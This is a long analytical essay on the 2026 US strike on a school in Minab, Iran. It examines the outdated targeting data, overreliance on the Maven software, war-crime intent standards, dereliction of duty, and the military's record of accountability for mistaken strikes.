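In 2013 the school building stood inside a compound belonging to the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images reviewed by Human Rights Watch show that a wall went up between the school and the rest of the compound in 2016, according to the organization's Akshaya Kumar in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026). By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website with photographs of girls in uniform.

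There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door, and no other country in the war appears to have Tomahawks. News organisations reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had found US forces probably responsible. The Los Angeles Times later reported that some Pentagon staff had known within hours. As of September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran had done it, and in July he said he doubted anybody would "ever be able to say what happened there".

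Estimates of the dead range from just over 150 to nearly 200, including about 120 children. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school, which could matter legally. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first impact and phoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If an American officer knew by then that children were inside and could have diverted the second missile, that part of the attack was not a mistake. If crews had programmed all the missiles in advance and nobody was watching, nobody on the American side learned anything new between impacts. No public evidence shows which of these happened.

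### How the school stayed on file as a base

Accounts of what went wrong inside the American targeting system come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. One of its reports, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times), describes how an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and entered a remark about them in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times in later years without correcting the database. In the New York Times' slightly different version, an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

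The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. The Government Accountability Office described it in 2020 as "unable to meet current needs", and its replacement is years late. The military also uses MIDB for its no-strike lists. A school filed as a naval base would probably have been missing from the no-strike list too, so a reviewer who checked a proposed target against that list would have found no conflict.

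Targeting staff were reportedly using seven-year-old images. The images' age alone doesn't explain the mistake, because an image from about 2019 should have shown the wall and the painted playground. Unless the image was unusually poor, either nobody studied it closely or somebody did and failed to recognise a school.

In late February, planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guards' navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and in the rush to settle targets it became a recommended target for the first day. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, although it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

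Vetting, an optional step in American doctrine, was another chance to catch the error. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign, and Central Command did vet targets before the war. If the school was one of them, the vetters missed information that reporters later found online. Otherwise, investigators need to know who left it out and why.

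Speed explains only part of the failure. The database had been wrong for about a decade, and an approver who studied the entry for a whole day would still have seen a naval facility. But a day would have given her time to ask for a new satellite image. Bill Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer who is generally cautious about calling mistaken strikes crimes, points out in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that a long military build-up had given planners every opportunity to choose the first day's targets carefully.

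Updating a target database can take a long time. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there. But before the first day in Iran, planners only had to check the thousand or so places they meant to hit, not every entry for the country. For the school in Minab, one recent image would probably have been enough.

### Human error, or too much trust in software

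Early reports played down the role of AI. In March, officials thought it unlikely that software had caused the error, and the New York Times relayed a description of it as a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation were telling Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff had expected the AI to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this.

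The two accounts can be reconciled. People had labelled the building a naval facility long before Maven existed, so the mistake didn't originate with the software. But staff who believed that Maven was checking the age of the data had less reason to check it themselves, and relying on software for a check it wasn't doing is also a human error. Natali Gbele made a similar point in Völkerrechtsblog in April, months before the later reports. She objected to separating human error from the software because the software affects what people see and how they judge it.

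Maven's supplier, Palantir, denied that it had to answer for the data fed into Maven or spot flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but they added that military users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. Some users thought the software was checking the data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, said that its analysts draw on all available sources, but it didn't directly answer questions about the mislabelled school.

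Marta Bo, however, writes in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that such systems include functions to flag how recent the data is and to prompt further checks. She argues that if Central Command had those functions and failed to configure them, that failure would itself break the duty to take precautions. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

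Bo may be right that Maven could display the age of data, and Palantir may be right that nobody had asked it to detect contradictions. The new feature suggests that an automatic check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that Central Command had one on 28 February. Investigators could resolve much of this by checking the software's settings and the contract.

The contract determines what Palantir owes the Pentagon, but a commander can't use it to pass on the duty to verify targets. Gbele argues that this duty now includes checking the reliability of any AI system that helps to select them. On her view, before anyone relied on Maven to check the age of its data, somebody at Central Command should have asked whether it did. Palantir could presumably have answered that question easily.

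### The Pentagon's report

Admiral Cooper of Central Command ordered the formal investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

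In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. There was no sign of a published report by mid-November.

A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline for as long as it calls the investigation unfinished. Congress may get the evidence another way. International Business Times' *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops* reports that Democrats have signalled that they will investigate the conduct of the war when they take control of both houses next year.

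### From a broken rule to a crime

Many violations of the law of war are not war crimes. Gabor Rona, in *The Iranian School Strike*, gives the example of the rule that captors must let prisoners of war have musical instruments. A camp commander who confiscates a guitar breaks the Third Geneva Convention, but no court would treat him as a war criminal.

Failing to take precautions in attack is much more serious, but it isn't a war crime in itself either. Rona, a law professor who took part in drafting the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, says the negotiators deliberately left it out because they thought the duty was too vague to justify punishing individuals. If planners could feasibly have checked the school and didn't, the United States broke the law and may owe reparation, but a prosecutor would have to prove more than that to convict any of the planners.

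A prosecutor could allege that someone directed an attack at civilians or a civilian object, or that the attack was indiscriminate, which includes an attack not directed at a specific military objective. In either case, the prosecutor would have to prove the accused's state of mind. Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of it. If an approver had a current photograph of the playground open on her screen for ten minutes, a court might well disbelieve her claim that she never suspected the target was a school.

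### When recklessness is enough

Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach, and therefore a war crime, to "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack and so cause death or serious injury. According to the ICRC's commentary, the word covers people who are not certain that a harmful result will follow but accept the possibility, such as an officer who shells a market square at noon, thinking that people may well be there and not caring. It doesn't cover ordinary negligence, such as shelling the square because of a misread map.

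The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this reading in its 2003 judgment against Galić, the commander at Sarajevo. Kumar quotes its statement that a "perpetrator who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". The judges also said that where the victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant.

Galić is an imperfect precedent for Minab. Galić's forces sniped at and shelled civilians for almost two years, so the judges were not dealing with one building that somebody had mislabelled in a database. They also wrote that an attacker must have been aware, or "should have been aware", that the victims were civilians. "Should have been aware" sounds like negligence, which the ICRC's commentary excludes. A court that took the phrase literally could convict many more approvers than one that required them to have noticed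 the risk.

The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin objects to using recklessness as the standard for the crime of attacking civilians. Commanders often know that a lawful strike on a military target will probably kill some people nearby. If accepting a risk to civilians were the same as attacking them, Ohlin argues, the law could no longer distinguish a deliberate massacre from collateral damage. His objection holds against a loose version of the test. Under a narrower version, only knowingly risking that the target itself was civilian would count as recklessness. This would cover an approver who suspects that a supposed barracks is a school, but not a commander who bombs a real barracks and expects two deaths in the house next door, since proportionality governs that decision.

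### The stricter test in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to "intentionally" direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, a person must act with intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Judges at the International Criminal Court have read this as excluding recklessness. For an attack on a building, the accused must have meant to hit a civilian object, so someone who mistook the building for a naval base lacked that intention.

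Article 32 leads to the same result by treating a mistake of fact as a defence if it shows that the accused lacked the required state of mind. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable. Judges are less likely to believe an officer who claims an unreasonable mistake, but if they accept that she thought the school was a base, they must acquit her of intentionally attacking a school. A mistake about the law usually isn't a defence, so she couldn't defend herself by saying she thought it was legal to bomb schools.

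Four approvers might sign for the same strike with different thoughts in mind.

| What the approver thought | Recklessness test | Strict Rome Statute test |
|---|---|---|
| "It is a school" | Crime | Crime |
| "It may well be a school, but I will sign anyway" | Probably a crime | Probably no crime |
| "It is a base", without checking | Probably no crime, unless the court accepts "should have been aware" | No crime |
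| "It is a base", after careful checks | No crime | No crime |

The tests differ most when an approver suspects that a target is a school and signs anyway, which is more common when approvals are hurried. In earlier work on autonomous weapons, Bo argued that requiring intent can leave a gap in criminal responsibility, because people may knowingly use a system that could hit civilians without wanting that to happen. The same gap can appear with decision support, when an approver knows that some of the nominations are wrong, but not which ones, and does not want to kill civilians.

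Bo argues that this gap may be easier to close in the Minab case. In her view, the failure to check was so plain and its result so foreseeable that it would be difficult to argue the targeting staff hadn't at least accepted the risk. Her argument works well for anyone who saw a current image, but it is much weaker for someone who saw only the words "naval facility", because that person may never have considered a fact that is obvious to a journalist with the right photograph.

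An international court is unlikely to apply either test soon. Rona notes that the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could make a declaration accepting the court's authority over events on its territory, but that might expose its own officials to prosecution.

### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It said the failure "went beyond negligence". The US acted recklessly and directed the strikes while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to the report as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

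The mission classified the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That wording closely follows the ICRC's list of war crimes under customary law. The Rome Statute has no separate offence of that name. A lawyer who thinks recklessness is enough under customary law could therefore agree with the mission, but one who strictly applies Article 30 of the Rome Statute could not.

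"Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* explains it as a credible basis for the allegation, enough to justify further investigation. The report is not legally binding. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled a debate on it for 21 September.

In Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly says that the council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran was the only party in the conflict to have committed war crimes. Her quoted reply doesn't address the wall, the playground or the age of the data. The administration has said in general terms that the United States does not target civilians. That answers an accusation of deliberate killing, but the mission alleged recklessness.

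The mission's finding is harder to apply to an individual because it attributes awareness to "the US" as a whole. One analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, some planners may have known that the images were old, and senior officers knew how little time there was. Together, these facts fairly describe a state that ran a serious risk. But a criminal court can't combine the analyst's knowledge with the commander's approval. It has to find one person who was aware of the risk and helped bring about the strike anyway.

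According to Reuters' account of the mission's report, the US failed to properly verify intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site before relying on it. This does not fit easily with the other evidence. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old label in a database and did not give a commander's presence as a reason for choosing the building.

Both accounts could be true. The database could explain why planners thought the school was part of the base, and a tip about a commander could explain why they wanted to hit it on the first day. The tip may instead have concerned the base as a whole, or been wrong. Until the Pentagon or the mission publishes the evidence for the tip, the misclassification is the better-supported explanation, because several news organisations have reported it and it fits the building's history.

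If planners had a tip that a commander was in the building, they had more reason to hurry than if the target had been the building itself, because he might have left within the hour. They would also have had a reason to check that morning whether he was there, and someone who looked might have seen children arriving with school bags. Even if planners had known it was a school and been right that a commander was inside, they would have had to weigh his death against the likely deaths of the pupils, and it is hard to see how the strike could have been lawful.

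### Where the lawyers disagree

Lawyers who have written about Minab mostly agree that, on the facts reported so far, the attackers failed to take feasible precautions. They disagree more about whether an honest mistake also breaks the ban on attacking civilian objects. Boothby thinks the attack appears to have broken it. Just Security takes a similar view, because the building had to actually be a military objective, but it notes that the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. Rona doubts that there was a breach if the attackers sincerely thought the school was part of the base. The answer makes little practical difference for a state that has already failed to take precautions, but it matters more for individuals because the possible war crimes are based on the ban.

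Boothby would call the strike a war crime only if someone intentionally directed it at civilians or a civilian object with the required knowledge. According to Just Security, a stale database entry falls well short of intent, and the military offence of dereliction of duty is more realistic because negligence can be enough. Kumar thinks recklessness can make the attack a war crime, though she acknowledges that experts disagree and that American military lawyers generally understand "willfully" to mean deliberately. In April, more than 100 international-law experts in the United States similarly said that the strike probably broke the law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

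These writers are partly answering different questions. Kumar relies on customary law and the Yugoslavia tribunal, where recklessness has solid support, while Just Security relies mainly on the Rome Statute, where recklessness has little. An American prosecutor would start from American statutes, which Rona thinks provide a more direct route.

Rona bases his argument on the War Crimes Act of 1996, which makes it a crime to violate certain articles of the 1907 Hague Regulations, a treaty on land warfare. Article 27 requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare, as far as possible, buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charitable purposes. Rona argues that a school can count as one of these buildings, and that failing to take precautions against bombing it is therefore a crime under American law even if it isn't one under international law. He adds that a later administration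 could still prosecute, because the Act allows the death penalty when a victim dies, and crimes punishable by death have no time limit for prosecution.

This is probably the weakest of the proposed routes to a conviction. Article 56 of the same regulations protects institutions dedicated to "education" and lists them separately from those dedicated to religion, charity, the arts and sciences, so the drafters could have mentioned schools in Article 27 but didn't. A defence lawyer would also point out that a person normally needs fair warning of what is criminal. American prosecutors brought their first charges under the Act only in 2023, against Russian soldiers accused of torturing an American, which is very different from a mistaken missile strike.

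Boothby also criticizes Iran for placing a school so close to a base. To him, this appears to be a clear breach of Article 58 of the Protocol, which requires governments to protect their own civilians from the dangers of military operations. Iran may well deserve that criticism, but under the Protocol, one side's violation doesn't release the other from its duties to civilians.

### An approver who did not know the data was old

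Suppose an approver at headquarters sees the Minab site labelled as a naval facility on her screen. The screen shows no date for the image, and she has a few minutes to decide. She believes Maven flags old intelligence, sees no flag and approves the target.

The reviewer has committed no crime under the strict Rome Statute test, because she meant to hit a base. She has probably committed none under the recklessness test either, because it requires her to have noticed a substantial risk that the building was civilian, and her trust in the software kept her from noticing one. Automation bias therefore strengthens her defence even though it makes her a worse reviewer. Hurry also strengthens her defence if it kept her from having any doubt.

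A court could reach a different conclusion if she suspected that the image was old and avoided asking because the answer would slow her down. Many legal systems treat someone who deliberately avoids the truth much like someone who knows it. A court that followed the phrase "should have been aware" in the Galić judgment could also convict her without proof of any suspicion, but it would be punishing something close to negligence. Dereliction of duty is easier to prove if she had a duty to check the image's date, but even that charge looks unfair if her superiors had told her that Maven checked it.

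### An approver who knew

Now suppose the screen shows the date and she sees that the image is seven years old. She knows the building can't move and that she could ask for a new image. She signs because she has 80 more nominations to clear before midnight.

She could have known that the image was old without knowing that the building was a school, since most naval bases are still naval bases after seven years. To establish recklessness, a prosecutor would have to prove that she realised there was a substantial risk that this one had changed, which depends on her training and what else she had seen. The case against her would be stronger if she had read that old entries were often wrong, or remembered the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The risk would also be hard to justify, since the building was fixed and waiting for a picture would probably have done the operation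 little harm.

If she had also read the analyst's remark from 2019, a court could reasonably find her reckless, because the remark concerned this building and the law presumes that a school is civilian in cases of doubt. A court applying Article 30 strictly might still acquit her if she thought the remark was probably mistaken, but it could convict her if she believed it and signed anyway.

Nobody has shown publicly that such an approver existed. The officials' account suggests that the remark never reached the people who approved the strike. If that is right, the people who attacked the school didn't know what the analyst had seen, and the analyst, who knew most about the school, had no part in the attack.

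### The officer who set the timetable

The officer who required staff to decide on a thousand targets in a few days may never have heard of Minab. Rona thinks that people like him, who made the policies behind the strike, may be more exposed to prosecution than those who carried it out. According to Just Security, a case against commanders is unlikely without evidence that someone specifically warned them about the school. Command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate, and the approver who didn't know the data was old probably didn't commit one.

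A prosecutor might try to use statistics instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one old entry in 200 describes a place that has since become civilian. A planner who orders strikes on 1,000 such places without new checks should expect to hit about five civilian sites. If the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one is more than 99 per cent. He doesn't know which building will be the school, but he can be practically sure that the list contains a civilian site. The prosecutor could argue that he is therefore aware that such a strike will occur "in the ordinary course of events".

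Most courts would probably reject that argument under the Rome Statute. Anyone who orders a large bombing campaign can be practically certain that some strike will be a mistake, however careful the staff are, and the law doesn't treat every such commander as intending to attack civilians. The statistics are more useful for proving recklessness, because then the court also asks whether the risk was justified. An officer who had new images taken of every fixed target and accepted the few remaining errors has a good defense, but it is hard to justify skipping this step to save time when weeks were available.

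The former Pentagon lawyer Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan have argued that many so-called mistakes result from failures that the military could have identified and predicted. The history of MIDB supports their argument, since auditors had criticised the database six years before the strike. But the audit's publication doesn't prove that this officer had read it or connected it with his timetable.

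He might also say that the president had demanded speed and that surprise would save American lives. The president's demand is at most a reason for the two to share the blame, and the need for surprise doesn't explain why nobody checked the targets during the build-up. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would probably need an email or meeting notes showing that someone told him staff had not rechecked the old entries, and that he told them to go ahead.

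## What a professional signature certifies, and how often the duty is enforced

An approver who carelessly signed off on the school in Minab as a target may not have committed a war crime. Her own service could still punish her, because American military law makes neglect of duty an offence regardless of intent. But the offence will make approvers careful only if they know what their signature certifies and expect somebody to check.

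### A charge that needs no intent to hit civilians

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the American armed forces, covers dereliction of duty. A prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, that she knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that she failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or inexcusable inefficiency. It doesn't matter whether she suspected that the target was a school. Neglect normally carries up to three months' confinement, but the maximum rises to 18 months and a bad-conduct discharge if somebody dies as a result.

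Someone who did her honest best but wasn't capable of the work has a defence. The Manual for Courts-Martial gives the example of a recruit who tries earnestly in rifle training but fails to qualify. An approver with 20 seconds for each target could similarly argue that she did as much as anyone could in that time.

Her exact duty is harder to identify. It could come from a regulation, an order, a standard operating procedure or the customs of the service. American joint doctrine asks staff to validate targets, and to confirm before a strike that a target still serves the plan and that its location is accurate. The commander is responsible for the decision. The legal adviser must give candid advice, and under the Army's rules of professional conduct her client is the Army, not the commander hoping for a favorable answer.

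None of this specifically requires an approver to read an image's date. If the local procedure lets her rely on the analyst's label, a charge of dereliction will probably fail. A command can therefore reduce the number of derelictions by requiring its approvers to check less.

More serious charges are hard to apply to mistaken strikes. Kumar explains that the military code lists no specific war crimes, so prosecutors have to use ordinary offences such as murder and involuntary manslaughter. She quotes Cox, who compares applying those offences to targeting with forcing a square peg through a round hole. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also says that mistakes and accidents that kill civilians do not by themselves violate the duty to take precautions.

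Refusing to sign is also risky. Military professionals have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but under the Manual for Courts-Martial a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it does so "at the peril of the subordinate". A lieutenant who turns down 40 unchecked nominations could be in trouble the same day, whereas if she signs them all, she will be in trouble only if one of them is wrong, somebody notices and an investigator traces the mistake to her. Signing is therefore safer for her career where the military seldom punishes careless approvals.

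### Affidavits, insurance claims and credit scores

Civilian institutions also ask people to sign documents that a process has prepared, and some of these cases have reached the courts. In 2010, lawyers defending American homeowners drew attention to the testimony of Jeffrey Stephan, who signed foreclosure affidavits for the lender GMAC Mortgage. In them, he claimed personal knowledge of each borrower's debt. He testified that he signed roughly 10,000 documents a month, or more than one a minute in a 160-hour working month, and he acknowledged that he did not read the affidavits in full.

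Stephan's statements were false even though most of the borrowers probably had missed payments, because he had sworn to knowledge he didn't have. An approver who falsely claims to have checked a target likewise misleads her commander, even if the man turns out to be a fighter.

Lenders suspended many foreclosures, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. People who had lost their homes received a little under $1,500 each. A federal judge sentenced Lorraine Brown, who had run a company whose employees forged signatures on more than a million mortgage documents, to five years in prison. But prosecutors seem to have rarely charged employees who only signed what their employers gave them.

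In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, compared with the Israeli officer's 20 seconds. Software flagged tests and treatments that Cigna did not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the denials in batches.

Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that it reviewed claims only after patients had received their treatment. Patients sued, arguing that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 a federal judge in California found that part of the case made a valid legal claim and let it continue, without deciding whether the patients' account was true. The dispute is about whether the doctor's name on a denial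 certifies that a doctor considered this patient or that a doctor approved of the rules the software applied.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar question in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, gave them a low score. European data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision.

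The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have said it decided nothing, and the lender could have said it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The victim of a mistaken strike could hear the same excuses from the engineers and the approver.

By the court's reasoning, an approver who accepts nearly every name above a certain score has decided little, even if she could have rejected any of them. The court didn't specify how much reliance is too much. Its ruling doesn't apply to armed forces at war, and it doesn't clear the person who relied on the score. But it supports judging approvers by how often they rejected nominations rather than by whether they could have.

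### The engineer's seal

Engineering has a stricter rule about signatures. Engineers licensed by American states may put their personal seal only on plans over which they had "responsible charge", usually defined as direct control and personal supervision. An engineer can have others do calculations, but she must have directed their work. She can lose her licence for sealing a stranger's finished plans after a quick look, even if the plans are sound.

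Missouri enforced this rule after two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how rods held up the walkways, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connection would hold. Jack Gillum had sealed the structural plans, and Daniel Duncan had managed the project under him. Neither man faced criminal charges, but both lost their Missouri licences. Gillum argued that he had delegated the work, but in 1988 an appeals court held that his seal made him responsible for it.

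Few people who approve AI-ranked targets could claim responsible charge of a list when other people chose its settings. A commander could claim it if he knew the test results, had folders sampled regularly and could stop nominations when the samples looked bad.

Militaries could adapt the rule by asking for two signatures. A senior officer would sign for the list as a whole, including its threshold, its error rate and the age of its data. The approver would sign for what she had personally checked about one target. She could honestly certify that she had looked at that morning's image, and nobody would take her signature as a guarantee of the software. If the list contained a seven-year-old image, the senior officer would have to explain why.

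### Why war is a harder case

Homeowners facing foreclosure could find out what happened because their lawyers could question Stephan under oath, and a patient can appeal a denial or sue. The families in Minab can't see the target folder or question the person who approved it. Iran has gone to court in the United States and four European countries, and some of the suits are still being registered, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays Iranian state television. State immunity will be a serious obstacle in the European courts, and American courts have dismissed earlier claims over combat.

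American families have had more access, though less than they wanted. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that in mid-November a brigadier general briefed at least three of the families in separate meetings. In a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, the Army concluded that commanders made every effort to protect the soldiers. Several relatives complained about a lack of accountability, and one said after a three-hour briefing that she wished she felt better.

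Publishing a target folder could reveal an informant or show an enemy what American satellites can see. That is a good reason to keep the folder from the public, but not from a court or congressional committee with the right clearances.

War also differs from the civilian cases in its urgency. Ten extra minutes on a claim cost Cigna money, but people may die if a reviewer spends that much longer on a mobile missile launcher. The engineer's rule would therefore suit fixed targets much better than urgent ones.

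Even though the courts were open and there was little urgency, the penalties for the foreclosure affidavits fell mainly on companies and came about only through outsiders with access to testimony. Gillum and Duncan lost their licences because an independent board had power over them personally. A bar can similarly discipline military lawyers, but commanders and analysts have no licence to lose, so only the armed forces decide whether to discipline them.

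### Who was punished for earlier mistakes

The disciplinary record after well-known mistaken strikes is uneven.

| Strike | Deaths | What investigators found | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, Afghanistan, 2015 (US) | 42 | The crew mistook a hospital for a building held by the Taliban, and some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of war | 16 people: one suspended from command and sent out of Afghanistan, six reprimanded, seven counselled, two retrained |
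| Car in Kabul, Afghanistan, 2021 (US) | 10, including seven children | Confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law | None |
| World Central Kitchen convoy, Gaza, 2024 (Israel) | 7 aid workers | Mistaken identification and serious breaches of orders and standard procedures | Two officers dismissed, three senior commanders reprimanded |
| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 (US) | More than 150 | Report unpublished | None announced by mid-November |

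Nobody has shown that an AI-ranked list produced the nominations in the first three cases, so those cases are a reasonable, though limited, guide to how these militaries treat mistakes when software isn't an obvious excuse.

In Kunduz, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which had given the military its coordinates. The aircraft had taken off early, and the crew did not have the no-strike list, which included the hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but court-martialed none of them. Kumar calls these measures minimal. She quotes the military's explanation that it normally reserves the term "war crimes" for intentional acts, a narrower reading than many international lawyers apply to Minab.

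Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport, drone operators watched a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, was carrying a bomb. An Air Force investigator later found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the missile launch, though he said it would have been easy to miss. Hours of surveillance didn't help once people had settled on the wrong explanation, and they made the final decision in a hurry. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to discipline nobody. His spokesman blamed the process and said no individual had been negligent.

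The Israeli military announced the dismissals four days after the World Central Kitchen strike. Its drones had hit three of the charity's cars one after another, although the charity had coordinated the journey with the military. The dead included British, Australian and Polish citizens and a man with American and Canadian citizenship, and their governments demanded answers. That pressure may explain the speed. The outcome is also consistent with militaries disciplining people for breaking rules rather than for killing the wrong people. Investigators identified broken rules after the strikes in Kunduz and Gaza, but after the Kabul strike they said the process had failed.

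If the second explanation is right, a fast targeting process could protect everyone involved from blame. An approver who spends 20 seconds on a name has broken a rule if the procedure requires her to read the folder, but not if it requires her only to confirm that the target is a man. In that case, an investigator could easily treat a teacher's death as another failure of process.

People who did the early work on a target are sometimes disciplined. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA dismissed an officer who had helped locate the target and reprimanded six other employees. This precedent matters for AI-ranked lists because the serious mistake may be in the data or the threshold.

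Famous cases probably make punishment look more common than it is. In 2021 the New York Times published Azmat Khan's investigation of more than 1,300 American military reports on possible civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. The military had dismissed most of the allegations as not credible, and some may have been false. But it had accepted more than 200 as credible, so a lack of proven deaths can't explain why the records show no findings of wrongdoing or discipline.

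The accountability gap therefore predates Lavender and the current version of Maven, because militaries had already been treating most mistaken strikes as errors for which no individual had to answer.

### Minab so far

The Pentagon ordered the Minab inquiry under a regulation known as 15-6, which lets a commander appoint an officer to find facts and recommend action, including discipline. The officer can't convict anyone. According to Kumar, one official told the American broadcaster NPR that the purpose was to determine "how this mistake happened". The Jerusalem Post reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike.

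The investigator came from outside Central Command, but the findings went back to it. A commander who receives findings about careless approvals also has to consider whether the pace he set caused the carelessness. The Kabul case had the same weakness, because Austin had asked two senior commanders responsible for the forces involved to recommend any discipline.

Congress has tried to speed up publication. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) says that in June senators sought to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon submitted the investigation. The Straits Times reports that by October a draft Senate defense bill also contained language to compel the release of other civilian-harm investigations, and that more than 70 Democrats had written to Hegseth about an "apparent lack of action and accountability".

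Delay could limit the available punishments. Under the military code, commanders generally have two years from an offence to impose minor punishments without a trial, and prosecutors have five years to charge dereliction. For Minab, these periods end in February 2028 and February 2031. A new administration taking office in January 2029 could still court-martial an officer for dereliction, but commanders could no longer impose the minor punishments, which they use much more often.

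Later strikes have added to the work. On 1 September, American strikes hit a wedding in the Iranian port of Kuhestak and killed five civilians, according to *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*, from the left-wing news site Truthout. The American military said it had aimed at a nearby communications tower. Vice President JD Vance doubted the Iranian reports but promised an investigation. Truthout found no sign of one, though the military could be investigating without announcing it.

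### More strikes and fewer investigators

If faster targeting produces more strikes, and the share that kill civilians by mistake stays the same, investigators will have more cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military can properly investigate 50 credible reports of civilian deaths a year. If it receives 40, it can investigate them all. If strikes increase tenfold and the reports rise to 400, it can investigate one in eight. An approver who signs carelessly is much less likely to be questioned about it, even though the rules haven't changed. If the military also cuts its investigators by 90 per cent, it can investigate only five of the 400.

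The American military has raised its pace and reduced its staff at about the same time. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, record and respond to civilian harm, with 133 actions grouped under 11 objectives. In a review dated 13 May 2026, the Pentagon's internal watchdog found that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by its deadline at the end of September 2025 (DoD Inspector General, 2026).

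The review attributes only part of this to the Trump administration. By February 2025, slow hiring and weak direction from a senior steering committee had already put the Pentagon behind schedule, with seven objectives mostly completed and four partly completed. That month, senior officials proposed closing or drastically shrinking the programme's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but many offices stopped work anyway, and one regional command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff by March 2025.

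The Advocate describes a poll in early 2025 in which Hegseth offered the commanders three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff but keep the programme working, keep only a small office in Washington, or close it. Every commander rejected closure, and nine chose the option that kept the most staff. Hegseth eventually cut several teams by well over 65 per cent. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that criticism may lead to a partial restoration.

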